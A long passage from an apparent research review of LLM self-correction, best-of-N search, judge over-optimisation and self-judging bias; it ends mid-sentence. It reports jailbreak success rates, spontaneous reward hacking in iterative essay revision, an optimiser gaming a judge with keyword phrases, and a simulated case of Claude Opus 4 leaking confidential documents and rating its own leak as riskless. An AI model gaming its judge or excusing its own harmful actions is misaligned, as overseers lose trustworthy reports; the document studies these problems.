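In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues classify the revisions in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on its own critiques and revisions, as an unfair test of self-correction because the later prompts asked for a harmless answer and the first did not. The revised answers may well have been safer, but the same instruction in the first prompt might have made the first answers safer too. A fair test of self-critique for safety has to include the same safety instructions in both stages.

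Huang and colleagues limited their negative result to reasoning. They thought revision might still improve style or safety, because a model can often detect an inappropriate answer even when it cannot find an error in a proof.

### What the 2026 results change

Stav and colleagues tested models from four developers on reasoning problems, expert-level questions and word games, without an answer key or outside feedback. When they pooled the models' results, revision improved performance on every benchmark. On SAT, it removed about 66% of errors on average. DeepSeek V3.1's score on the open-ended part of BBEH rose from 35.3% to 47.0%, a much larger gain than any Huang and colleagues saw without an answer key. The claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning is no longer accurate.

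Gains were larger on tasks rated as requiring more reasoning and having answers that are easier to check. Two stronger models rated the 23 BBEH tasks, and the rank correlation between ratings and gains was 0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for ease of checking. Logic puzzles of the "who owns the zebra" kind gained 16.2 points, while film recommendation, which rated low on both, lost 4.3. Deciding which answer people would prefer seems closer to recommending a film than to solving a logic puzzle, so these results give limited reason to expect similar gains in alignment. None of the benchmarks tested harmful requests or long-form answers.

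A model may also revise nearly every answer, whether or not the answer needs it. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue for a set of target words, Haiku changed its clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. A very high rate of changes is a useful warning sign because anyone can measure it without knowing the right answers.

Two of the older objections still apply. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote among several independent answers, so the same computation might have achieved more if used another way. They checked that the revision prompts added no new facts about the task, but the SAT revision prompt includes instructions for checking each clause, while the first prompt contains only the request for a solution that satisfies them all. A better first prompt might therefore have produced some of the gain. Self-critique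 is also least needed on some of the tasks where it works best, such as SAT, because a short program could check a solution perfectly.

The strongest model in the study, Gemini Pro, gained only about one point on each part of BBEH. Stav and colleagues suggest that Gemini Pro may already correct itself while reasoning, as Lu and colleagues suggested of other reasoning models. Kamoi and colleagues had noted that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to recognise and fix its own mistakes as it worked.

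A model that finds an error may still fail to fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that all three models were worse at correcting their errors when told where the errors were, although the cause is unclear. *AhaPro* (2026), which tests reasoning on picture puzzles, distinguishes two ways a model can fail after noticing a conflict. It may not come up with a better answer, or it may come up with one and not adopt it. Generating more candidate answers would help with the first problem, but the model needs better judgement to overcome the second.

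### How a critique can act like a training step

Wang and colleagues offer a theory of how a model could revise its answers without changing its weights. They treat the prompt as a list of triples, each with the question $x$, an answer $y_i$ and a score $r_i$. RLHF-style training uses the same kind of information to adjust a model's weights. Wang and colleagues ask whether a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, could get a similar effect from the triples in its prompt alone.

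The proof uses a much simpler setting than language. Questions and answers are lists of numbers, and the correct answer is a linear function of the question. The model's current prediction for a question $x$ is $Wx$, where $W$ is a matrix. The reward for an answer $y$ is $-\|Wx-y\|^2$, so answers closer to the prediction have higher rewards. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that falls as $W$ gives the better-scored answer a higher reward relative to the other.

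Suppose that $y_1$ has a better score than $y_2$ and that $x$ has length 1. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ then moves the prediction by

$$2\eta\,\beta_2\,(y_1-y_2), \qquad \beta_2=\frac{e^{-\|Wx-y_2\|^2}}{e^{-\|Wx-y_1\|^2}+e^{-\|Wx-y_2\|^2}}.$$

The prediction moves in the direction from the worse answer to the better one. The step is larger when the prediction is closer to the worse answer, because this increases $\beta_2$. If the prediction is 0, the better answer is 1 and the worse answer is −1, then $\beta_2$ is one half, and a step size of 0.1 moves the prediction to 0.2. If the critic had scored the worse answer higher, the same step would have moved the prediction to −0.2, so an inaccurate critique does harm in the same way as a wrong label in training.

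A transformer can compute this step with attention, the operation that lets it combine information from different parts of its prompt. Wang and colleagues construct a layer with two attention heads. One selects the answer with the higher score, and the other averages both answers, weighted by their closeness to the prediction. The step is the difference between the two results. To handle a ranking of $N$ answers, they use $N-1$ blocks, each with three heads and a further layer that removes the answer the block has just processed.

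The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. It leaves open whether pretraining on text produces them, whether real language models revise their answers this way, and whether a critique in words behaves like a numerical score. It also assumes the scores are given, so it doesn't show whether a model scores its own answers accurately.

Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial problems of this kind, and the models learned to use scored answers in the prompt to improve their predictions. They did worse as random scores replaced more of the true ones, and a 5-layer model did much worse than deeper ones. Training can therefore produce this ability, at least when models are trained on exactly this task.

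### Checking-as-Context

Wang and colleagues also tried the idea on two real models that had already had alignment training, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat. In their method, Checking-as-Context, a model answers a question, reviews the answer and then answers again with the review in its prompt.

The first test was BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. Revision reduced bias in most categories for both Vicuna and Llama-2, although Llama-2 did slightly worse on physical appearance. Vicuna improved most in the categories where it checked its answers most accurately, as the theory predicts.

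In a separate test with the Qwen-1.5 family, a 1.8-billion-parameter model failed to improve its answers even when given the correct critique. Improving an answer therefore takes both a good critique and the separate ability to use it, which the smallest models may lack.

The second test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The attacks in the first two columns use the adversarial suffixes from the RAIN experiments, while AutoDAN generates attacks as readable instructions.

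| Model and method | Suffix built for each request | Transferred suffix | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, no defence | 95% | 90% | 91% |
| Vicuna, Checking-as-Context | 1% | 0% | 29% |
| Llama-2, no defence | 38% | 41% | 12% |
| Llama-2, Checking-as-Context | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With RAIN, the two suffix attacks still succeeded against Vicuna 7B 72% and 55% of the time. The comparison with Checking-as-Context is rough, because the success rates without a defence were slightly lower in RAIN's tests. The difference is still large, and Checking-as-Context needs only one review and one new answer.

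One likely reason is that the new prompt includes a verdict that the first answer was harmful, which a model with alignment training can easily follow with a refusal. The models' checks were correct almost every time, whereas LLaMA 7B's accuracy on its own answers was near chance in the RAIN experiments. But every request in the attack test was harmful, so the test did not measure how often the same check would turn a good answer to a harmless question into a refusal.

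### Revising for moral reasons

A simpler form of revision, called moral self-correction, leaves out the critique and repeats a general instruction, for example to avoid bias and stereotypes. A group at Michigan State University has studied how it works, mostly in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, repeated such instructions for up to ten rounds. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, performance reached its best level in the first round and stayed there. Performance at producing less toxic text improved more gradually and levelled off within about six rounds on average. The model also became more certain of its answers over the rounds.

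This pattern has been observed but isn't guaranteed, and a stable answer can still be a bad one. The researchers also measured how closely the model's internal activations matched a direction associated with toxicity. When they inserted an instruction to be immoral at the second, fifth and eighth rounds, the activations immediately moved towards toxicity, even after several rounds of moral instructions.

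In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue that the correction is superficial. They used Mistral 7B, a model without safety training, and found that moral instructions hardly changed its activations on the toxicity measure. They also read 300 of its attempts to make text less toxic. In 87%, the model tended to keep the offensive phrase and add milder text after it. In one example, the model wrote that a footballer had been suspended for calling the opposing team "a bunch of cowards". Later versions kept the phrase and added that many people had found the remark offensive and that she had apologised.

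The repeated phrases are better evidence than the activations. A model might need to represent an offensive idea internally to avoid it, so a small change in activations does not prove that nothing useful happened. But adding milder text could lower the toxicity score of a whole passage without removing the offence. The football example is less clear than it looks, since a reporter may have good reason to quote an insult.

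Revision also succeeded more often when the frozen model already ranked the right answer highly, and the same was true of selection.

A model may be able to fix an answer without understanding what was wrong with it. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, tested this by showing models two of their own answers from different rounds and asking which was less toxic. Mistral 7B succeeded less often at this than at making its text less toxic. On BBQ, the revision instructions made it worse at naming the stereotyped group for four of the six kinds of bias tested.

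*Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that a model had successfully corrected, and asked whether the biased version stereotyped a particular group. The answers were right 67% of the time for gender, 65% for age and 63% for nationality, compared with about 50% for guessing on a yes-or-no question.

The design of the questions suggests how a model could correct a biased answer without recognising the bias. In the BBQ questions that the group used, the text never gives enough information to say which person fits the stereotype, so the correct option is always some form of "unknown". A model told to avoid bias can simply choose that option every time. Mistral 7B's accuracy on questions about age rose from 58.6% to 87.0% with the instruction alone, and to 99.3% when it also reasoned in writing. The model did improve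 on the test, but this does not show that it would notice bias in a text where the safe choice was less obvious.

The same tendency to follow instructions can also make a model less safe. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) found that a safety-trained model with only 3.8 billion parameters corrected its answers well, which suggests that earlier alignment training matters. But when the researchers told models to make their answers biased, none refused reliably, and Llama-2 70B became more biased on every test. Anyone who relies on this kind of revision therefore has to control the instruction that starts it.

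## Why more search can make answers worse

Generating more candidate answers produces more good ones, but also more that the judge scores too highly. Past some point the second effect can outweigh the first, and the judge's score keeps rising while true quality falls. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking, and it can happen even when the model's weights don't change.

### A rare answer that fools the judge

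Suppose half of a frozen model's answers are good, one in a thousand is bad, and the rest are mediocre. The judge scores the good and mediocre answers correctly but gives the bad ones the top score, perhaps because they cite invented sources in a confident tone. Best-of-N returns a bad answer whenever it draws one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^N$. It returns a good answer if it draws at least one good answer and no bad ones.

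| Draws (N) | Returns a bad answer | Returns a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Quality peaks at nine or ten draws. The judge is right about 99.9% of the model's ordinary answers throughout, but that figure is a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers that a large search selects.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports the same rise and fall for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a small reward model as the judge. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 draws. On BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks unlike the ones the judge handled well, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

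More search does less harm when the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts. Such a judge can rate a bad answer as highly as the good ones but no higher, so if best-of-N breaks ties at random, the bad share in the example levels off at 0.2% as N grows. RAIN's individual verdicts are yes-or-no, but the averages that guide its search can still rank a bad answer above good ones.

### The loss that no method can avoid

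Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any inference-time method can do with an imperfect judge. The method may draw answers from the frozen model, see how probable each one was, and ask the judge to score it. The judge can be a separate reward model or the frozen model itself. Let $r^*$ be an answer's true quality and $\hat r$ its score. The judge's error on a prompt is the mean squared difference over the frozen model's ordinary answers:

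$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\right].$$

If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the judge in the example gives a score of 1 to bad answers whose true quality is 0, then $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001.

The second quantity is a coverage coefficient. It compares the frozen model with a better model $\pi^*$, whose quality the method tries to match:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

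If $\pi^*$ is the frozen model restricted to its good answers, $C$ is one divided by the share of the model's answers that are good. For example, $C$ is 2 if half are good and 100 if 1% are.

The method's loss is the average true quality of $\pi^*$ minus that of the answers the method returns. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, and any $C$ from 16 up to the largest value the frozen model allows, there is a case in which the loss is at least

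$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$, that is about 0.08 on the scale from 0 to 1, and more computation can't remove it. $\varepsilon^2$ is an average over ordinary answers, but the errors may all lie among the good ones. If good answers make up 1% of all answers and contain all the error, the mean squared error among them is 0.1, or a typical error of 0.32. A method that uses only the scores can't locate the errors. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular judge may do much less damage.

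### Why best-of-N degrades

Best-of-N can make an answer up to $N$ times more probable, so in the worst case the judge's errors fall on answers that are rare in ordinary sampling but likely to appear among $N$ draws. Suppose the judge overrates one answer in $N$ by $e$ and scores the rest correctly. Its mean squared error is $e^2/N$, so if that error is $\varepsilon^2$, then $e = \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. For large $N$, the draws include an overrated answer about 63% of the time, and best-of-N picks it if the overrating lifts it above the rest. With a larger $N$, the same average error can therefore consist of rarer, larger mistakes.

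Leaving out constants and logarithms, the upper bound that Huang and colleagues prove for best-of-N's loss is

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term falls as extra draws make a good answer more likely, and the second rises as they expose more of the judge's mistakes. The best $N$ balances the two, but even with that $N$, best-of-N can fall short of the optimum. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks by a factor of 1,000, so does the unavoidable loss, but best-of-N's worst-case loss shrinks only by a factor of 100. When a task's answers are simply right or wrong, however, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is close to optimal.

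KL divergence, the distance that RLHF normally penalises, gives little warning of this. For best-of-N it is at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Each answer has a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, the share of answers that score below it. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of $N$ draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$ because $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ for the best draw. Ties between answers can only lower the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values and finds that the true divergence can level off while the formula's value keeps growing.

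Between 10 and 1,000 draws, the bound rises only from 1.4 to 5.9, while the bad share in the example rises from 1% to 63%. The coverage coefficient is more sensitive. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for a wider family of divergences. One of these bounds implies that the coefficient for best-of-N's own output is at most $N^2/(2N-1)$, or roughly $N/2$. That limit rises from about 5 to 500 over the same range.

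### Stopping before the top score

Huang and colleagues propose a method, InferenceTimePessimism, that penalises a high coverage coefficient instead of a high KL divergence. It multiplies each answer's original probability by the weight

$$w(y) = \max\left(0, \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets how cautious the method is and $\lambda$ makes the new probabilities sum to one. The weight grows in a straight line with the score, whereas the weight in the RLHF optimum grows exponentially.

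In the example, suppose mediocre answers score 0, good ones 0.9 and bad ones 1, with $\beta = 0.2$. Then $\lambda$ is about 0.5, and the weights are 0, 2.0 and 2.5 respectively. Bad answers make up 0.25% of the output, no matter how many draws are available.

The method samples from this distribution by first drawing a batch of answers and using their scores to estimate $\lambda$. It then applies rejection sampling with these weights and returns the first answer it accepts. In the example, it would accept every bad answer it checked, but it would also accept 80% of the good ones, so it would nearly always return a good answer. Best-of-N instead searches the whole batch for the highest score.

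This protection has drawbacks. The best $\beta$ is about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, but a user seldom knows either number, so choosing $\beta$ requires labelled examples. The method also needs more draws. The number grows as $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^{2/3}$ for best-of-N at its best setting, which means ten times as many draws at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, ignoring constants and coverage. The method can also reject unusual answers that are truly better, which is why Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative.

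In the experiments, InferenceTimePessimism clearly outperformed best-of-N only when the reward model was weak. With 8,192 draws from Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% compared with ordinary sampling, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%, and best-of-N was slightly ahead. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, even though the comparison favored InferenceTimePessimism by using its best $\beta$ and a fixed, very large $N$ for best-of-N.

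Yu and colleagues penalise unusual answers individually. They train a small network on typical answers to reproduce the reward model's internal features. The network's error is larger for answers unlike those it has seen, so they subtract that error from the reward model's score. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy at 512 draws from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy was 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%, so using the reward model lowered accuracy on those tasks.

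### Two replies from 2026

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the earlier paper's conclusion that best-of-N is suboptimal, although Block is an author of both. They argue that because people usually compare answers instead of giving them true scores, the natural goal is a high win rate, meaning that the selected answers often beat the frozen model's ordinary ones. They measure the judge's error the same way, as the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order. On these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier worst cases depend on rare answers of very high value, which hardly affect a win rate because an outstanding answer beats an ordinary one no more often than a slightly better answer does.

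Best-of-N still over-optimises on these measures when $N$ is too large, because part of the bound grows in proportion to $N$. Sriraman and Block's simpler fix is to keep the top $1/M$ of the answers by score and return one at random. The user still has to choose $M$. With $M = 10$, bad answers in the example make up about 1% of the top tenth, so they stay at about 1% of the output whether there are ten draws or 10,000.

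The right measure depends on the task. A win rate counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as an answer slightly worse than its rival. That seems reasonable for comparing summaries, but not for deciding how often a model may give out instructions for a weapon. For safety, the better goal is average quality with a heavy penalty for serious harm, and the original criticism of best-of-N still applies under that goal.

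*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) drops the other two papers' assumption that a single score can represent what people prefer. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No score can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The paper's algorithm, Best-of-Nash, has the judge compare every pair of answers in a batch. It then finds a mixture of answers that, according to the judge, no single answer beats more than half the time. In this example, it would return each answer a third of the time.

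| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average quality | Beating the frozen model's ordinary answers | Not losing to any alternative |
| What people want | A numerical score | A ranking | Any set of pairwise preferences |
| Judge's error | Squared error of its scores | Share of pairs in the wrong order | Squared error of its predicted preferences |
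| Best-of-N at its best $N$ | Can be suboptimal | Optimal up to a logarithm | Not analysed; Best-of-Nash is optimal up to a constant |

The unavoidable loss in this more general setting grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient instead of its square root, so poor coverage does more damage. Hosseini and colleagues also use a much stricter coefficient, the highest for any possible target, which equals one divided by the probability of the model's least likely answer. That number is extremely large for long texts, so the method has almost no useful guarantee there. Best-of-Nash also doesn't cure over-optimisation. If the judge prefers the bad answer in the example to every other, Best-of-Nash returns it whenever it is in the batch, just as best-of-N does.

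With 64 draws from a finetuned Llama 3 model, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.5%, close to that of a version trained with DPO. Another language model decided the winners. The win rate was still rising at 64 draws, so these results don't show whether it would fall with more.

### Essays that improved only for the judge

Revision can over-optimise too, since each round changes the answer to suit the judge. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this on 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both judge and author. In each of five rounds, it gave the essay written feedback and scores from 1 to 10, then rewrote it in response.

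The judge scored grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality, using a rubric that the author also had. The team hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays by the same rubric. Three people rated each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. A third set of scores came from an "offline" judge, which was the same model but had no access to the earlier rounds and did not influence the revisions.

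With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, so a general tendency of GPT-3.5 to overrate essays can't explain the gap. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where the judge and the raters both saw steady improvement. In the other areas, human scores stalled after one revision or fell in the last few.

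In one published example, GPT-3.5 revises an essay about a student who learns to lead a choral speaking team. The first revision mostly rephrased the story, yet the judge raised its score for detail from 5 to 8. The second used grander words, such as "torrential rain" for "heavy rain", and added a few general sentences about leadership at the end, and its score for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round GPT-3.5 returned the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7, which shows how noisy a single score can be.

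Whether the author and the judge saw the same history mattered more than how much history they saw. Pan and colleagues let each role see either one or three earlier rounds, which gives four combinations and 92 runs per model. The judge's scores diverged from the human ones when both roles saw the same history, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the roles saw different histories, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. With only 23 essays, the study could have missed a smaller gap in the other settings.

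With GPT-4, the scores were still too high, but human ratings rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Both models are old, and their difference is a reason not to assume that current models behave like GPT-3.5.

### Tests on newer models

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, write, grade and twice revise complete projects. The average score rose from 59% to 76%, though about half of the change from round to round was within the grader's noise. Models that had not guided the revisions also graded the results. Excluding projects by Claude Haiku 4.5, they gave an average of 78% to final versions revised with feedback and 74% to those revised without it. These grades show no sign of the decline in the essay experiment. But two revisions are not much search,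 the grades come from models, and the graders had a report on whether the code ran, while an essay judge has nothing equivalent.

Human evaluations are mixed but partly encouraging. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026), three people compared 40 pairs of stories blind, and all tended to prefer the version revised after feedback. In *LLM Review* (2026), a study of creative writing, the judge's scores for concepts and logic rose slightly until the fourth round and then declined. Human ratings agreed closely with the judge's, so the decline was probably real.

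Scores can also rise when the substance has hardly changed. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) used Qwen3.6-35B to review and edit 984 scientific papers over ten rounds, and reported higher overall scores for 36% of them. The editor could change the text but could not run new experiments, and in one setting the prompt allowed it to invent results.

None of these studies repeats the full essay experiment with a current model in both roles, many rounds, and human ratings on the judge's own scale. Current models may be less prone to the problem, but nobody has shown that they are free of it. The gap can be far larger when a model is trained on its own verdicts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model came to approve 94% of its answers while only 20% were correct.

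### Detecting the problem

The simplest safeguard is a held-out judge, which scores the results but has no part in the search. The gains are more likely to be real if its scores rise along with those of the judge guiding the search as $N$ or the number of rounds grows, but if only the guiding judge's scores rise, the search has probably gone too far. Both judges can be the same model if the held-out one sees each answer without the history, as the offline judge did in the essay experiment. A different model is safer, because two copies of one model may both overrate the same bad answer.

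People should spot-check the answers that the search returns, not ordinary samples. In the example, a set of 50 ordinary answers has a 5% chance of including a bad one, but the chance rises to 99% if each of the 50 is selected from 100 draws. People should also keep checking new material after tuning the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to adjust it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. An automatic optimiser had also learned to wrap its explanations in stock phrases containing keywords that the judge rewarded, which a person would notice at once.

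The last safeguard is a cap on search. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain where the cap should lie when answers are right or wrong. Suppose that the judge's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-N improves at first and then gets worse, because the highest scores eventually belong to wrong answers. Let $g$ be the gap between the means divided by the gap between the standard deviations. The turning point is then roughly

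$$N^* = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}.$$

If the means are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the turn comes at about seven draws. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it comes at about 3,000. A cap that suits one judge or task may therefore be far too high for another. Yano and colleagues estimate the two curves from unlabelled scores by assuming that the higher-scoring group is the correct one. That assumption fails when the judge systematically prefers wrong answers, so it is safer to set the cap by raising $N$ on a few hundred labelled prompts until true quality stops improving.

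## Whether a model can judge itself fairly

A model may judge other models' answers accurately and still be too lenient with its own. Some of this leniency depends on where the answer appears in the prompt, and a developer can reduce it by moving the answer to a new conversation. A more serious concern is that the writer and the judge share weights, so a fault in the model's goals could affect both.

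### The same action, rated in different places

*Self-Attribution Bias* tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated an action's correctness or risk differently depending on where the action appeared in the conversation. In the baseline format, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, the action was the model's own last reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model acted and rated the action in a single reply. The researchers compared ratings of the same action, so a model's preference for its own writing style can't explain the differences.

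In one test, models wrote patches for bugs in real software and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. A patch counted as correct if it passed the project's tests. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting a tie as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

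| Where GPT-5 rated its own patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In the turn after writing it | 0.92 |
| In the same turn | 0.89 |

When GPT-5 rated patches in a new conversation, it put the incorrect patch above the correct one in about one pair in 100. That rose to about eight in 100 in the next turn and 11 in the same turn. The AUROC fell because the ratings of incorrect patches rose more than those of correct ones, whereas an equal rise would not have changed the order.

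In another test, focused on security, the researchers added comments to the code that looked like notes from its maintainers and encouraged unsafe practices. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed this advice, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it was presented as the model's own work.

Individual ratings sometimes changed completely. For example, Claude Opus 4 leaked confidential documents by email in a simulated office. It sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

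Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before rating the risk of code did not consistently reduce the bias. Stating who wrote the code also made little difference in a new conversation, where average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, another model or nobody. The bias therefore seems to arise because the model has just produced the action, so removing the words "your answer" from a review prompt is unlikely to help much.

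### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

Developers often test a judge on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. In the coding tests, the bias mostly disappeared on such examples, even when the researchers presented them in the conversation as the judge's own work. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC on GPT-5's patches was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. That comparison involves two different judges, but the researchers also had several models rate one another's code, and the bias was strongest when a model rated its own.

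A developer who relies on fixed examples may therefore choose the wrong approval threshold. Suppose the ratings of incorrect patches in the test set follow a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A threshold of 7 would let through about 2% of those patches. If the average rises to 6 when the model rates its own incorrect patches, the same threshold would let through about 25%.

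Fixed examples can sometimes reveal a model's bias in judging its own work. In 200 computer-use scenarios written in advance, many of them involving scams, some ratings shifted when the action was presented as the model's own. But finding no shift on fixed examples can't rule out the bias. A better test has the model produce its own answers and then rate them in exactly the format that the final system will use.

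The study used short, simple tasks, so it doesn't show how large the bias is for an agent that has been working for hours.

### Errors that a model doesn't correct

A related weakness appears when nobody asks the model to review its work. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error, such as a statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The model could then respond to the message or continue its reply. Models that readily corrected the error in a user's message often finished their own reply without correcting it.

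Let $A_{\text{user}}$ be the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer when the error is in the user's message, and $A_{\text{own}}$ the share when it is in the model's reply. The self-correction blind spot is

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}.$$

Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models that were not trained for long reasoning, meaning that their recovery rate was that much lower for errors in their own replies than for errors in a user's message. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of those in its own reply. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial questions to mistakes in multi-step mathematics, some of which other language models had actually made.

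The effect was large even though the models had not made these errors themselves, whereas *Self-Attribution Bias* found little effect from inserted code. The results probably differ because *Self-Attribution Bias* asked models for a rating, while Tsui measured whether they would correct an error without being asked. A method that always asks for a critique avoids part of the blind spot.

The 64.5% figure also doesn't estimate how many everyday errors a model could catch. Tsui separately collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the models saw these errors in a user's message, they caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models knew enough to catch at least this share, and possibly more, but the result suggests much smaller gains from presenting an answer as someone else's.

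### What "Wait" changes

Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. The table shows how often models recovered from an error in their own reply, averaged over three sets of problems. The last column covers a related reasoning model, or the same model in reasoning mode.

| Model | Without "Wait" | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
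| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

The models clearly had much of the knowledge they needed. But every reply in this test contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a correct answer. That matters in ordinary use, where revision can also make a correct answer wrong.

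Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. People who write or choose model answers prefer polished ones, so the data contains few examples of someone making a mistake and correcting it. In five common finetuning datasets, the median answer contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hmm". In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Finetuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though most of the test problems were mathematical and fewer than 2% of the examples were. This result supports the explanation, as does the small or negative blind spot of reasoning models.

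Tsui also examined the activations of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The average difference between the two conditions gave a direction associated with whether the error was in the user's turn or the model's. Moving the activations towards the "user" side made the models correct more of their own errors, while random changes of the same size generally did not. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

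### A spectral theory of the blind spot

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a mathematical explanation. It treats an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state. A matrix $J_t$ describes how the disturbance changes at step $t$, and the product of these matrices, $F$, describes how it changes over the whole text. The spectral radius $\rho$ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of $F$. Applying $F$ repeatedly makes a disturbance die away if $\rho$ is below 1 and can make it grow if $\rho$ is above 1. According to the theory, a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \ge 1$.

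The reported spectral radii are 1.31 and 1.22 for two conventionally finetuned models with blind spots above 60%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%. These values fit the theory, but the two pairs were also trained differently, and Tsui's explanation uses training to account for the difference in blind spots, without needing the spectral radius.

The account of "Wait" is weaker. A correction word supposedly works if its relative effect on the internal state, $\kappa$, satisfies

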